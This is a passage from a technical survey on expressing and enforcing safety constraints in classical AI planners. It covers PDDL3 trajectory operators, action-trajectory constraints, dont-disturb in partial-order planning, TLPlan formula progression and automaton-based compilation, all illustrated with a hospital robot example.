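The operators apply only to facts in the model, and a mistake here is easy to overlook. In the hospital model, a canister has no location of its own while the robot carries it. A designer who translates "no canister is ever in the ward" literally as `always (not (in canister ward))` has therefore written a constraint that the ward plan satisfies. The version at the start of this section avoids the problem by combining the robot's position with its load. For some harms, such as noise that wakes the patients, the model may have no relevant facts, and the designer has to extend it before any operator can help.

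PDDL3's other limitation is that it constrains only states, although Gerevini and Long saw value in constraining which actions a plan contains. Suppose the robot can open the gate either with its badge or by forcing the lock, and the model records only that the gate is open afterwards. The two plans then have identical state trajectories, so no state constraint can allow one and forbid the other. The designer could add a fact that records a forced lock, but she would have to edit the action to do so.

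*Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) proposed constraints on the sequence of actions instead. It gives a formal example similar to the gate, in which two actions have the same effect but different preconditions. Both are possible in the initial state, and the same final action completes the plan after either one. A constraint requiring one of the two actions accepts one plan and rejects the other, which no state constraint can do because both plans pass through the same states.

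Their language keeps five of the PDDL3 operators (`always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`) and applies them to action names, so a single `always` constraint can ban forcing the lock. Here `at-most-once` counts occurrences of an action, so it would permit opening the gate once even if the gate had been open at the start. The state version would forbid that opening if the gate had been closed in between.

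They also add two operators, `pattern` and `always-next`. `pattern` requires certain actions to occur in a given order, possibly with others in between. `always-next` requires one kind of action to follow another immediately. With it, the hospital could require the robot to close the gate directly after every loaded drive from the store to the yard. A plan couldn't end with that drive, because the robot would still have to close the gate.

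Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala tested the idea on 160 problems from five domains of the 2006 competition. They wrote constraints meant to help LAMA, a widely used classical planner, solve more problems in two domains and find shorter plans in the other three. They translated the constraints into ordinary preconditions, effects and goals, then ran LAMA for up to 30 minutes per problem.

| Domain (number of problems) | Solved without constraints | With action constraints | With PDDL3 state constraints | With LTLf constraints |
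|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks (30) | 15 | 22 | 18 | 11 |
| Storage (30) | 20 | 30 | 28 | 13 |
| Rovers (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Travelling purchaser (30) | 30 | 30 | not expressible | 17 |
| Openstacks (30) | 30 | 30 | not expressible | 5 |
| Total (160) | 135 | 152 | 86 of 100 | 66 |

In Storage, where hoists move crates into depots, LAMA's plans often blocked an entrance with a crate. The constraints made it fill the farthest areas first and lift each crate at most once. They shortened plans by about 40 actions on average in the travelling purchaser domain, where trucks buy goods at markets and take them to a depot, but slightly lengthened plans in Trucks and Storage.

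The results show that a planner can handle action constraints with little overhead, and that some of these constraints have no counterpart in PDDL3. They are weaker evidence about safety specifications, because the researchers chose each constraint to steer LAMA towards a good plan. In the purchaser domain they even selected the truck and its route. A safety constraint is more likely to exclude the plan the planner would have found first. PDDL3 state constraints also helped almost as much as action constraints on the two domains where LAMA had struggled, with 46 problems solved compared with 52.

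### Hard constraints in the 2006 competition

The Fifth International Planning Competition was the first large test of the new operators. Gerevini's *5th International Planning Competition*, the organisers' presentation of the results, reports that the deterministic part had 978 problems in 36 variants of seven domains. Twelve planners competed, and five could handle features of PDDL3.

One category combined hard trajectory constraints with actions that take time. Gerevini and colleagues describe four domains with such variants:

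- In the travelling purchaser domain, at most one truck could be at a market at a time, every truck had to be used, and goods had to reach a depot by a deadline after loading.
- In Storage, a hoist could lift each crate at most once and stay outside a depot only for a limited time, and incompatible crates could not stand next to each other.
- In Trucks, packages had delivery deadlines.
- In Pipesworld, which models batches of petroleum products in a network of pipelines, some deadlines were fixed and others started when a certain condition became true.

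Few of these resemble the safety conditions that Gerevini and Long mentioned. In Storage, the organisers use the term "safety condition" for the rule that all hoists must be inside a depot in the final state, which an ordinary goal could express. In another variant of the purchaser domain, they use it for a condition that is only a preference. The rule about incompatible crates is closer to a real safety constraint, since it could represent chemicals that must not be stored together. Most of the others concern deadlines, workload or the order of deliveries.

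SGPlan5, from the University of Illinois and Washington University in St. Louis, took three first places in this category, and MIPS-XXL, from the University of Dortmund, took three second places. No other planner placed, so the published tally covers only three of the four domains.

SGPlan5 divides a problem into subproblems, each with its own part of the goal. Its designers observed that most constraints involve only a few closely related parts of a problem, so most fall within a single subproblem. For constraints that span several subproblems, the planner adds a penalty for each violation and raises the penalties until the separate plans are compatible. The penalties are only used to guide the search, and a finished plan still has to satisfy every hard constraint.

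Within a subproblem, SGPlan5 makes a rough plan from each state to the goal and discards the state if that plan would miss a deadline or break another trajectory constraint. This saves a great deal of search, but SGPlan5 builds the rough plan without considering trajectory constraints, so it can discard a state even though a better plan from there might have satisfied them. This kind of error is less dangerous for a safety specification, because the planner may miss a valid plan but won't accept a forbidden one as a result.

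MIPS-XXL translates each trajectory constraint into a temporal formula and then into an automaton. It writes the automaton back into PDDL as extra facts and actions, so that each step of the plan also moves the automaton forward. The goal then requires every automaton to finish in an accepting state. An extended version of the planner Metric-FF can search the resulting problem, which has no trajectory constraints. If that search runs out of time, MIPS-XXL switches to a systematic search that stores states on the hard disk.

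The rankings are weak evidence of how well either approach handled hard constraints in absolute terms. The organisers ranked planners in each domain by the number of problems solved and the quality of the plans, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, then added up first and second places. Only two planners won places, so a second place could reflect a narrow gap or a wide one. In Trucks, teams could also avoid the constraint operators by choosing an equivalent version that expressed the deadlines as facts switched on and off at fixed times. ICAPS's *Results, Evaluation and Awards of the Deterministic Part of IPC-5*, the official results page, warns readers not to conclude that one planner is generally better than another.

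The organisers' later assessment, *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini and Saetti, 2009), reported significant progress overall but listed "dealing with strong constraints" among the important issues that still needed research.

Later deterministic competitions appear not to have repeated the hard-constraint category, so there is no series of results for measuring progress since 2006. Work on the language has continued, and in 2025 Mantenoglou and colleagues published compilers for `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`, which they tested on domains from the latest competition. These compilers don't cover operators with numerical deadlines. A designer who wants the gate closed within two steps of each opening therefore can't use `always-within` with them, and would have to add facts to the model that count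 the steps.

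## Protecting conditions in partial-order planners

Planners had to keep conditions true for part of a plan long before PDDL3 let designers specify this as a requirement. The hospital robot needs the gate open when it drives into the yard, so no step between opening the gate and driving in may close it. Partial-order planners, which many researchers favoured in the early 1990s, record every such dependency. Weld and Etzioni built their safety constraints on this mechanism.

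### Causal links and threats

A partial-order planner leaves two steps unordered until it has a reason to put one first. It begins with a plan of only two dummy steps. "Start" has the facts of the initial state as its effects, and "Goal" has the goal conditions as its preconditions. The planner then picks a precondition that no step supplies yet and looks for a step that makes it true, either one already in the plan or a new one. It records the choice as a causal link, which consists of the supplying step, the condition and the step that needs it.

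A threat is a step that could delete a link's condition and could still fall between the link's two steps. Penberthy and Weld, in *UCPOP* (1992), describe a planner with four ways of removing a threat:

- put the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition;
- put it after the step that needs the condition;
- if the planner hasn't yet decided which object the step acts on, rule out the object that would cause the conflict;
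- if the step deletes the condition only in certain circumstances, add a subgoal that those circumstances do not hold when the step occurs.

If none of these works, the planner goes back and changes an earlier choice. The plan is finished when every precondition has a link and no link is under threat.

Suppose the planner has chosen the yard route for one canister. The goal requires the gate to be closed, and the gate is closed in the initial state, so the planner first tries a link from Start to Goal. The step "open gate" threatens this link, and the planner can't resolve the threat because the step must come between Start and Goal and always opens the gate. The planner therefore drops the link and adds a "close gate" step to supply the condition. The table lists the remaining threats and how the planner removes them.

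| Condition | Supplied by | Needed by | Threat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in store | Start | Load | Drive to yard | Drive to yard after loading |
| Gate open | Open gate | Drive to yard | Close gate | Close gate after driving to yard |
| Robot in yard | Drive to yard | Close gate | Drive to lab | Drive to lab after closing gate |
| Gate closed | Close gate | Goal | Open gate | Open gate before closing it |

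The remedies set the order of every step except "load" and "open gate". Those two can happen in either order, so this one plan represents both six-action yard plans.

Penberthy and Weld illustrate the fourth method with a briefcase whose contents move with it. The goal is to have a dictionary at the office and a paycheck at home, and the paycheck starts at home in the briefcase. Taking the briefcase to the office threatens the link for "paycheck at home" only if the paycheck is still inside. The planner adds the subgoal that the paycheck not be inside when the briefcase moves, and achieves this with a step that takes the paycheck out.

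A causal link usually protects a condition only for as long as the plan needs it. Once the robot is in the yard, for example, closing the gate threatens nothing. A link from Start to Goal, however, spans the whole plan. A planner that required such a link for a fact true at the start would in effect enforce PDDL3's `always` for that fact. This doesn't work for the ban on canisters in the ward, because a link protects a single fact, while the ban rules out only the combination of two facts, the robot being in the ward and a canister being on board.

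### What dont-disturb requires

Weld and Etzioni considered several more expressive ways to describe harm but chose a narrower kind of constraint that an ordinary partial-order planner could check quickly. A utility function, which ranks states by desirability, could force the agent to examine every plan to find the best one. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would be intractable. Existing planners that accepted goals about periods of time seemed too inefficient.

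The constraint `dont-disturb(C)` takes a logical sentence C, whose free variables can stand for any object. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here Cθ is the sentence after the substitution, and ⊨ means that the description on the left implies that sentence. A partially ordered plan must satisfy the constraint in every order of actions that it allows.

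Unlike `always`, `dont-disturb` exempts violations that exist at the start, such as a canister already left in the ward. The exemption applies to each object separately. In Weld and Etzioni's example, all files belonging to a user called Gore must be protected from reading. If one of them is already readable, the agent needn't protect it but mustn't make the others readable. When the initial state is fully known, a program could reproduce `dont-disturb` in PDDL3 by writing one `always` constraint for each instance of C that is true at the start.

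The exemption also guarantees that any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is consistent, whereas no algorithm can decide consistency in every case for ordinary constraints over time. Weld and Etzioni allow `dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))`, which they interpret as requiring that the truth value of every instance of P stay unchanged. This interpretation works only if the definition is applied to P(x) and ¬P(x) separately, because their conjunction is never true at the start.

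Their informal description is slightly stricter than the formula because it forbids any action that makes C false. If the agent protects Gore's readable file and later makes it readable again, the second change makes C false for that file. The formula permits this change because C was false for the file at the start.

### How the planner enforces it

Before adding a step, the planner compares each of the step's effects with each constraint. The function `violation` returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint, which is "true" if the effect always breaks it and "false" if it never does. The ban on canisters in the ward requires that the robot is not in the ward or the canister is not on board. For the effect "robot in ward", `violation` therefore returns "canister on board".

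Whenever the result is anything but "false", the planner must choose one of four responses:

- *Disavow.* If the effect was already true in the initial state, add the step anyway.
- *Confront.* If the effect occurs only under some condition, add the step and a subgoal that this condition be false when the step occurs.
- *Evade.* Add the step and make sure that the condition returned by `violation` is false afterwards. The planner uses regression, which means working out what must hold before the step, and adds the result as a subgoal.
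- *Refuse.* Leave the step out and look for another way to achieve the subgoal.

Weld and Etzioni give a software agent that has to free disk space the constraint "f is a file or f is written to tape". Deleting `paper.tex` makes the first condition false, so `violation` returns "`paper.tex` is not written to tape". The agent can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront it, because deletion is unconditional. It must copy the file to tape first or not delete it.

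In the canister problem, the step "drive from store to ward" also leaves the planner only evasion and refusal. Evasion requires that the canister not be on board after the drive. Driving doesn't change the robot's load, so regression gives the subgoal that the canister not be on board before the drive. The planner can't achieve this subgoal on the loaded trip because the robot can unload only in the lab, so the planner refuses the step and routes the robot through the yard.

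The planner thus derives the precondition that the designer would otherwise write by hand, and it does the same for the drive from the lab. It would also reject a new action for loading canisters in the ward, because the action would make "canister on board" true while the robot is there.

Disavowal, taken literally, can permit a forbidden plan when a constraint combines several facts. Suppose the robot starts in the ward with nothing on board. It could drive to the store, load the canister and drive back through the ward to the lab. "Robot in ward" was true in the initial state, so the planner may disavow that effect and add the drive. But the constraint was satisfied at the start and the drive breaks it, which violates the formal definition. The forbidden plan is also two actions shorter than the one through the yard. A safe version of the test would check whether the constraint was already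 broken at the start. For constraints on a single fact, the two tests give the same result.

### Cost and evidence

Each call to `violation` takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of facts in the constraint once it is in standard form. A drive changes two facts and the ban mentions two, so the check is trivial. Evasion also requires regression, and disavowal requires a search through the initial state.

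The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing steps leaves fewer plans to explore, but the remaining ones may be much longer, and Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may never halt. This matters for an agent that should decline orders it can't carry out safely, because the planner can't report that no safe plan exists while it is still searching.

`violation` may also return a condition that is stricter than necessary when the planner has left an object undecided, such as when it has chosen "drive to some room" but not which room. The planner still won't accept a harmful plan, but it may miss a safe one. Weld and Etzioni believe an exact test would take exponential time in the worst case.

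Weld and Etzioni give no run times and describe no controlled experiment. The closest figures are for UCPOP, the planner they took as their model, without safety constraints. On an IBM workstation, it solved six small problems in 0.51 to 2.41 seconds each, after considering 11 to 24 partial plans. The briefcase problem took about half a second. Penberthy and Weld also proved that every plan UCPOP returns is correct and that, with a suitable search strategy, it finds a plan if one exists. The timings show that the underlying method worked on small problems, but not how much `dont-disturb` would slow it down.

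### Cleaning up afterwards

`restore(C)` is defined the same way, but it applies only to the last state, Wₙ, and the goal takes priority over it. The planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint. It then looks for effects that violated a `restore` constraint and adds a cleanup goal for each.

Suppose the hospital leaves "gate closed" out of the goal and uses `restore` instead. The first phase may produce a plan in which the robot opens the gate, drives to the lab through the yard and leaves the gate open. In the second phase, the planner can insert "close gate" between the two drives. A planner that could add steps only at the end would have to send the robot back from the lab to close the gate.

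If the planner can't achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next, without revisiting its choices from the first phase. If it chose to force the gate's lock in the first phase and no action repairs locks, it will leave the lock broken, although using the badge would have kept it intact. Letting the planner revisit the first phase would fix this, but might lead to an exhaustive search.

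Weld and Etzioni report that the problem didn't arise in the cases they examined, including a software agent that searches old mail files for a message and then recompresses the files. They say this is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse. `restore` is therefore least reliable for irreversible damage, which a designer should cover with `dont-disturb`.

The first version of PDDL blurred this distinction. Its manual, *PDDL* (McDermott, Ghallab and colleagues, 1998), includes a `:safety` constraint and illustrates it with the rule about tape backups. The manual exempts violations that exist at the start, but it also allows a plan to break the constraint temporarily if the condition is true again at the end. The ward plan would satisfy a `:safety` ban on canisters in the ward, because the robot has left the ward by the end. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*,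 the subset of the language for the 2000 competition omitted safety constraints, along with other features that had gone unused at the competition.

### Difficulties the authors admit

Weld and Etzioni don't claim to have found the right way to formalise harm. They treat constraints as commands to the agent and offer no method for working out which ones a user needs, so the agent can still cause any harm that nobody has listed.

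Their constraints also can't express that some damage is acceptable in moderation. An agent that cooks an omelette has to break eggs, but it shouldn't break more than it needs. They suggest a `min-consume` constraint for valuable resources, and note that satisfying it might require examining every plan to find the one that consumes the least.

Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. `dont-disturb` restricts only the agent's own actions, so Weld and Etzioni consider adding an argument that names whose actions it covers. If the argument were "everyone", the agent would also try to prevent violations by other people, which they expect users would find extremely annoying. The agent might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for danger.

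They regard the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important to relax. If the agent doesn't know whether one of Gore's files is protected, the initial description doesn't imply that it is, so the formula allows the agent to make the file readable even though it may have been protected all along. Assuming complete information rules this case out, but an agent on a real computer would meet it often.

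Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, study plans that must succeed in every state the world might be in, without sensing. A planner using the same idea would test `dont-disturb` separately for each possible initial state. In some of those states Gore's file is protected, so making it readable would violate the constraint, and the agent would have to leave it alone.

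## Checking temporal formulas during forward search

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each new effect separately, because a partial-order plan doesn't fix the complete state between its steps. A planner that searches forward from the initial state has a complete state at every point. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) describes TLPlan, a forward planner that attaches to every state it reaches a temporal formula that the rest of the plan must satisfy. TLPlan discards the branch if the formula becomes false. Bacchus and Kabanza's main aim was to speed up the search, but the same method can enforce safety conditions.

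### Progression

Progression takes a formula and a state and produces the formula that the trajectory must satisfy from the next state onward. In the table, Progress(f, s) is the result of progressing f through s.

| Formula | Result of progressing it through state s |
|---|---|
| p, without temporal operators | TRUE if p is true in s, otherwise FALSE |
| ¬f | ¬Progress(f, s) |
| f ∧ g | Progress(f, s) ∧ Progress(g, s) |
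| f ∨ g | Progress(f, s) ∨ Progress(g, s) |
| ○f (next) | f |
| □f (always) | Progress(f, s) ∧ □f |
| ◇f (eventually) | Progress(f, s) ∨ ◇f |
| f U g (until) | Progress(g, s) ∨ (Progress(f, s) ∧ (f U g)) |

The last three rules split a condition into a part about the present, which the planner can check immediately, and a part about the future. For example, □f requires f now and □f again from the next state. TLPlan then simplifies the result by replacing "TRUE ∧ f" with f and "FALSE ∧ f" with FALSE.

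Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a trajectory starting in s satisfies f exactly when the part after s satisfies Progress(f, s). So if Progress(f, s) is FALSE, no continuation can satisfy f, and if it is TRUE, every continuation does.

Two formulas from the canister problem show how this works. The first is the ban on canisters in the ward:

B = □¬(robot in ward ∧ canister on board)

The second is the `at-most-once` constraint on the open gate:

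A = □(gate open → H), where H = (gate open) W □(gate closed)

Bacchus and Kabanza give no rule for weak until (W), but the rule that follows from its definition has the same form as the rule for U. The table shows what remains of each formula after each state, with repeated parts written once.

| After state | Ward plan: B | Ward plan: A | Yard plan: B | Yard plan: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | B | A | B | A |
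| s₁ | B | A | B | A |
| s₂ | **FALSE** | A | B | A ∧ H |
| s₃ | | A | B | A ∧ H |
| s₄ | | A | B | A ∧ □(gate closed) |
| s₅ | | | B | A ∧ □(gate closed) |
| s₆ | | | B | A ∧ □(gate closed) |

The ban, B, stays the same from state to state until the robot breaks it. The robot breaks it in s₂ of the ward plan, so the rule for □ gives FALSE ∧ B, which simplifies to FALSE, and the planner does not extend the plan beyond s₂.

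The at-most-once formula records the gate's history. When the robot opens the gate, the formula gains H, which requires the gate's next closing to be permanent. When the robot closes the gate in s₄, H becomes □(gate closed), and a second opening would make the whole formula FALSE. This happens in s₁₀ of the two-canister plan that closes the gate after each crossing.

### The search loop

TLPlan starts with the initial state, the designer's formula and an empty plan. For a state s with formula f and plan P, it does the following:

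1. If s satisfies the goal, return P.
2. Compute f′ = Progress(f, s).
3. If f′ is FALSE, abandon this branch.
4. Choose an action whose preconditions are true in s. If there is none, abandon this branch.
5. Apply the action to get the next state s′, add the action to P, and return to step 1 with s′ and f′.

When a branch fails, the planner goes back to an earlier choice in step 4 and tries another action.

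The loop tests the goal before it progresses the formula, so it never checks the plan's last state. Suppose the robot's charger is in the ward, and the goal is that the store is empty and the robot is at its charger. The planner could return the plan "load, drive to the ward", which ends with a canister in the ward. Skipping that check doesn't matter if the formula only guides the search, but a planner that uses the loop to enforce a safety condition must check the last state too.

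That final check needs a rule for what happens after the plan ends. Bacchus and Kabanza use LTL on infinite trajectories, so they extend a finite plan by repeating its last state forever. They justify this by the classical assumption that only the agent changes the world, which the hospital's moving conveyor belt would violate.

Nothing changes after the last state, so □p, ◇p and ○p are true there exactly when p is, and p U q is true there exactly when q is. The yard plan passes the final check for both formulas because it ends with no canister in the ward and the gate closed.

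This reading matches LTLf for formulas without "next" but can differ for formulas that use it. For example, if a plan stops just after opening the gate, the last state repeats with the gate open. The plan therefore violates even the weak-next version of the two-step gate rule, although it satisfies that version under LTLf.

### Rules for many objects and many goals

TLPlan's formulas can refer to all objects of a certain kind. Bacchus and Kabanza require each quantifier to have a bound, as in ∀[x: protected(x)] f, which means f is true for every protected x. The planner looks up the objects that satisfy the bound in the current state and writes out one copy of f for each, so the set of these objects must be finite.

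The position of the quantifier determines when the planner looks up these objects. Consider two rules about files:

- ∀[x: protected(x)] □ protected(x)
- □ ∀[x: protected(x)] ○ protected(x)

The first formula covers only files that are protected in the initial state, and progression through s₀ turns it into a separate "always" condition for each such file. This is what Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` requires for a single kind of fact. The second formula also covers files that become protected later.

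Without quantifiers, the time for one progression step grows linearly with the length of the formula. With k nested quantifiers over N objects, the progressed formula can have on the order of Nᵏ parts. Bacchus and Kabanza report that they rarely needed to nest quantifiers more than three deep. Some formulas also grow from state to state, so TLPlan stores each repeated part only once.

Advice about a good plan often depends on the goal, and a designer doesn't want to rewrite it for every problem. TLPlan therefore has an operator GOAL, where GOAL(p) is true if p is true in every state that satisfies the goal. In the blocks problem, one rule tells the planner not to pick up a block from the table unless the goal places it on another block:

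□ ∀[x: clear(x)] ((ontable(x) ∧ ¬∃[y: GOAL(on(x, y))]) → ○¬holding(x))

In general, evaluating GOAL(p) means proving that the goal implies p. TLPlan avoids this by requiring the goal to be a list of facts whenever a formula uses GOAL, so the planner only has to check whether p is on the list.

### Advice for the search and requirements on the plan

A formula in such a planner can serve as control knowledge, which helps the planner avoid unpromising plans, or as a temporally extended goal, which defines the acceptable plans. Kabanza and Thiébaux stressed in *Search Control in Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (2005) that these uses are fundamentally different, even though TLPlan has the same notation and technique for both.

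Suppose a designer notices that the robot has no reason to open the gate before loading a canister. She adds this as control knowledge:

□((gate closed ∧ robot empty) → ○ gate closed)

This removes one of the two yard plans but keeps the other, which is just as short. But if the ward is closed and the robot starts in the lab, it must open the gate while empty to reach the store. The rule then excludes every plan, and TLPlan reports failure although the robot could do the job. Running the planner again without the rule would find a plan.

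If the hospital had forbidden an empty robot to open the gate, failure would be the correct result, and dropping the formula would produce a forbidden plan. The planner reports the same failure whether the formula is a prohibition or advice, so the designer needs to record which formulas are advice.

A formula that excludes too little slows the search if it is control knowledge, but allows harm if it is a safety condition.

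Kvarnström and Doherty (2001) point out in *TALplanner* that TLPlan doesn't guarantee that its final plan satisfies the control formulas. Even ◇FALSE, which no trajectory can satisfy, never progresses to FALSE, because each progression step returns ◇FALSE again. If a designer includes "the robot eventually reports to the nurse" among the control formulas, TLPlan may return a plan in which the robot never reports.

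TALplanner treats its control formulas as part of the goal, so every valid plan must satisfy them. It can't discard an unfinished plan just because a formula is still false, since a later action might make it true. It therefore derives weaker conditions that every beginning of a valid plan must satisfy, and discards only the unfinished plans that violate them.

### How much control knowledge helps

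Bacchus and Kabanza tested TLPlan on a 200 MHz computer with 128 MB of memory. In the blocks domain, they compared three control formulas, each adding a further rule to the one before:

- Never dismantle a tower that already fits the goal.
- Never add a block to a tower that the planner will have to take apart.
- Never pick up a misplaced block from the table until its destination is ready.

With all three rules, TLPlan solved random 100-block problems in about 8 minutes without backtracking, and its plans were at most twice the optimal length. The other planners tested could solve problems with up to about 11 or 12 blocks. When TLPlan searched for the shortest plan, it solved 18-block problems in 42 seconds on average with the rules, but took more than 1,000 seconds for 7 blocks without them.

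The results were similar in two transport domains. In one, a briefcase carries objects between locations, and TLPlan solved all 37 problems in under 0.2 seconds each. IPP, one of the best planners at the 1998 competition, failed on five of them after running for at least 27 minutes on each. In the other domain, trucks and aircraft deliver packages. TLPlan needed at most 15 seconds for each of 30 problems, while BLACKBOX, another leading planner, needed more than a minute for all but one and nearly 27 minutes for the slowest. TLPlan's plans were also shorter for 29 of the problems and the same length for one.

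These comparisons are unequal because TLPlan had expert advice that IPP and BLACKBOX lacked. But advice alone didn't guarantee success. The older planner PRODIGY had 11 control rules for the blocks domain and still failed on 6 of 10 problems with 9 blocks. Its rules referred to the planner's internal choices, whereas TLPlan's refer only to the domain.

TLPlan received an award for "distinguished performance of the first order" at the 2002 planning competition, according to the University of Toronto's *TLPlan* page.

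In an earlier paper, also called *TALplanner*, Doherty and Kvarnström compared two versions of their planner with TLPlan. One version used progression. The other evaluated the original formulas on the trajectory so far, without storing progressed formulas. All three programs ran on the same computer, used the same control rules, and tried actions in the same order.

| Blocks | TLPlan | TALplanner with progression | TALplanner with evaluation |
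|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 s, 15 MB | 14 s, 8 MB | 14 s, 7 MB |
| 280 | 4,298 s, 104 MB | 394 s, 21 MB | 474 s, 9 MB |
| 460 | 32,303 s, 179 MB | 3,208 s, 40 MB | 1,900 s, 10 MB |

Doherty and Kvarnström attribute most of TALplanner's speed advantage over TLPlan to better-optimised code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the underlying logic. The effect of progression is clearer from the two versions of TALplanner, one with it and one without. Neither was consistently faster, but with 460 blocks the version with progression used four times as much memory because it stored a formula for every state.

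None of these experiments measures how much harder planning becomes when a safety condition is enforced. The researchers chose control formulas that leave easy plans available, but a safety condition can rule out the easiest plan, as the ban on canisters in the ward does.

### Branches that are doomed before the formula is false

Progression detects a violation once the formula and the states so far make it certain. The violation may have become unavoidable much earlier, when no sequence of available actions could prevent it.

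The store might also have a one-way door into a small room whose only exit leads to the ward. If the robot carries a canister into this room, it can never deliver the canister without breaking the ban. But the canister isn't in the ward yet, so progression still returns B and the planner keeps searching. If the room has ten light switches that the robot can operate, the planner may examine all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations before it gives up on the branch.

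Requirements to achieve something have the same problem. Bacchus and Kabanza mention an action that uses up a resource the plan will need later. After such an action, progression leaves the formula "eventually p" unchanged even though p has become impossible. Progression can also miss contradictions within a formula. It never reduces ◇(gate open ∧ gate closed) to FALSE, although it reduces □(gate open ∧ gate closed) to FALSE in the first state.

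Bacchus and Kabanza reply that this doesn't make the method unsound, because progression never discards a plan that could still satisfy the formula. In practice, the method's usefulness depends on whether progression discards enough of the other plans. A complete test could also take exponential time with known algorithms, because deciding whether any trajectory could satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete even without quantifiers. Such a test would still ignore what the available actions can do.

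They also suggest that the user can add a safety formula to exclude the conditions that make success impossible. In the example, the formula would forbid the robot to enter the small room with a canister. This works well if the user has noticed the trap. But the formula is control knowledge, and if someone later adds a second exit from the room, it will exclude good plans. Other planners try to recognise doomed states automatically.

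### Guiding the search towards an extended goal

Control knowledge could keep a planner from exploring many branches that cannot satisfy the goal, but TLPlan disables it when the goal is a temporal formula. Kabanza and Thiébaux explain that the GOAL modality then has no fixed set of goal states to refer to. In their example, a care robot must walk Mrs Smith to the bathroom, then get her a coffee, and give the nurse a message if it meets her on the way. The advice "keep hold of an object until you reach its destination" depends on which of these tasks the robot is working on.

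They break the extended goal into a series of ordinary goals during the search. The planner translates the temporal formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the infinite trajectories that satisfy the formula. To satisfy the goal, a trajectory must take the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often. The planner picks a transition on a path towards such a state and treats the condition for taking it as the current goal. In the control formula, GOAL refers to this condition until the planner switches to another transition and restarts the formula. If a choice doesn't lead to a plan, the planner backtracks.

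The planner still progresses the control formulas, because there are many of them and each step takes little computation. The automaton checks the extended goal, including the "eventually" conditions that progression alone can't refute. It also allows plans that repeat forever, such as a patrol between two rooms.

Kabanza and Thiébaux added this method to TLPlan and reused its control rules unchanged. They compared the method with TLPlan's mode for extended goals, which has no control knowledge.

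| Task for the care robot | With control knowledge | Without control knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one object | 0.04 s, 6 actions | 5.88 s, 2,448 actions |
| Deliver three objects in a given order | 0.11 s | Out of memory after 163 s |
| Help Mrs Smith, with a message for the nurse | 0.93 s | Out of memory after 192 s |

The method is short-sighted because it considers one intermediate goal at a time. It might take Mrs Smith to the nearest bathroom when another is closer to the kitchen, where the robot has to go next. A poor choice of transition can also leave the control rules with nothing to apply to. In the patrol task, the resulting plan made the robot close and reopen two doors unnecessarily.

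Rules written for ordinary goals can also conflict with an extended goal. The rule to hold an object until it reaches its destination would exclude every plan if the hospital required the robot to put each canister down for inspection on the way. Kabanza and Thiébaux found no such conflicts in their two test domains, which they attribute to the rules' cautious wording, but they can't rule them out in general. Such a conflict can make the planner miss a valid plan but not accept a forbidden one, because the automaton checks every plan against the extended goal.

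## Compiling constraints into ordinary planning problems

TLPlan and TALplanner check temporal formulas inside the planner, so adding the same checks to another planner requires reprogramming it. A compiler instead translates a problem with constraints into one without them, whose plans correspond to the valid plans of the original. An unmodified planner can then solve the constrained problem, and any later improvement to that planner helps with constraints too.

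Compilation also gives the search better guidance. Many fast planners use a heuristic to estimate how far a state is from the goal. They often compute it by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false, so it works only for goals made of facts. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) points out that TLPlan prunes violations of safety conditions well but searches blindly for anything it has to achieve. If a compiler records the status of each formula as facts, the heuristic can estimate how much of the formula remains to be satisfied.

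### Automata as extra facts

Progressing the `at-most-once` constraint on the open gate produced only four different formulas, including FALSE. Each can serve as a state of a finite automaton that reads the plan's states one at a time and stores only the information needed to check the constraint.

| Automaton state | If the gate is open in the next state | If the gate is closed in the next state |
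|---|---|---|
| Never opened | In first open period | Never opened |
| In first open period | In first open period | Closed again |
| Closed again | Violated | Closed again |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The compiler adds a fact for each automaton state and makes every action update these facts. It also extends the goal to require that the automaton finish in an accepting state, which here means any state except "violated".

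Baier and McIlraith use nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for the same observation. The planning facts record every state the automaton could be in. If no states remain, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the planner can abandon the branch. The automata can also contain variables, so one automaton can express a rule about all canisters.

Baier and McIlraith tested the method on 64 problems from three domains with a version of the heuristic planner FF. It solved 60, while TLPlan solved 35, even with extra control knowledge. FF was at least 100 times faster on 16 of the 35 problems both solved. Baier and McIlraith call these results unsurprising because they compared a heuristic planner with a blind one. They also wrote the goals themselves, and their published examples are tasks to achieve, such as opening all doors, delivering objects and closing the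 doors again. The results therefore provide little evidence about prohibitions, which progression already handles well.

### Where automata become too large

The number of states in an automaton can grow exponentially with the length of its formula. Suppose a robot must visit each of n rooms, in any order. A single automaton for the whole requirement has to track which rooms the robot has visited, so it needs 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten rooms. Baier and McIlraith avoid this by building a separate two-state automaton for each room and requiring all of them to accept, which takes only 20 states in total for ten rooms. This works when "and", "or" and "not" join separate temporal formulas, but a single nested formula can still produce a very large automaton. In their experiments, no automaton had more states than the size of its formula.

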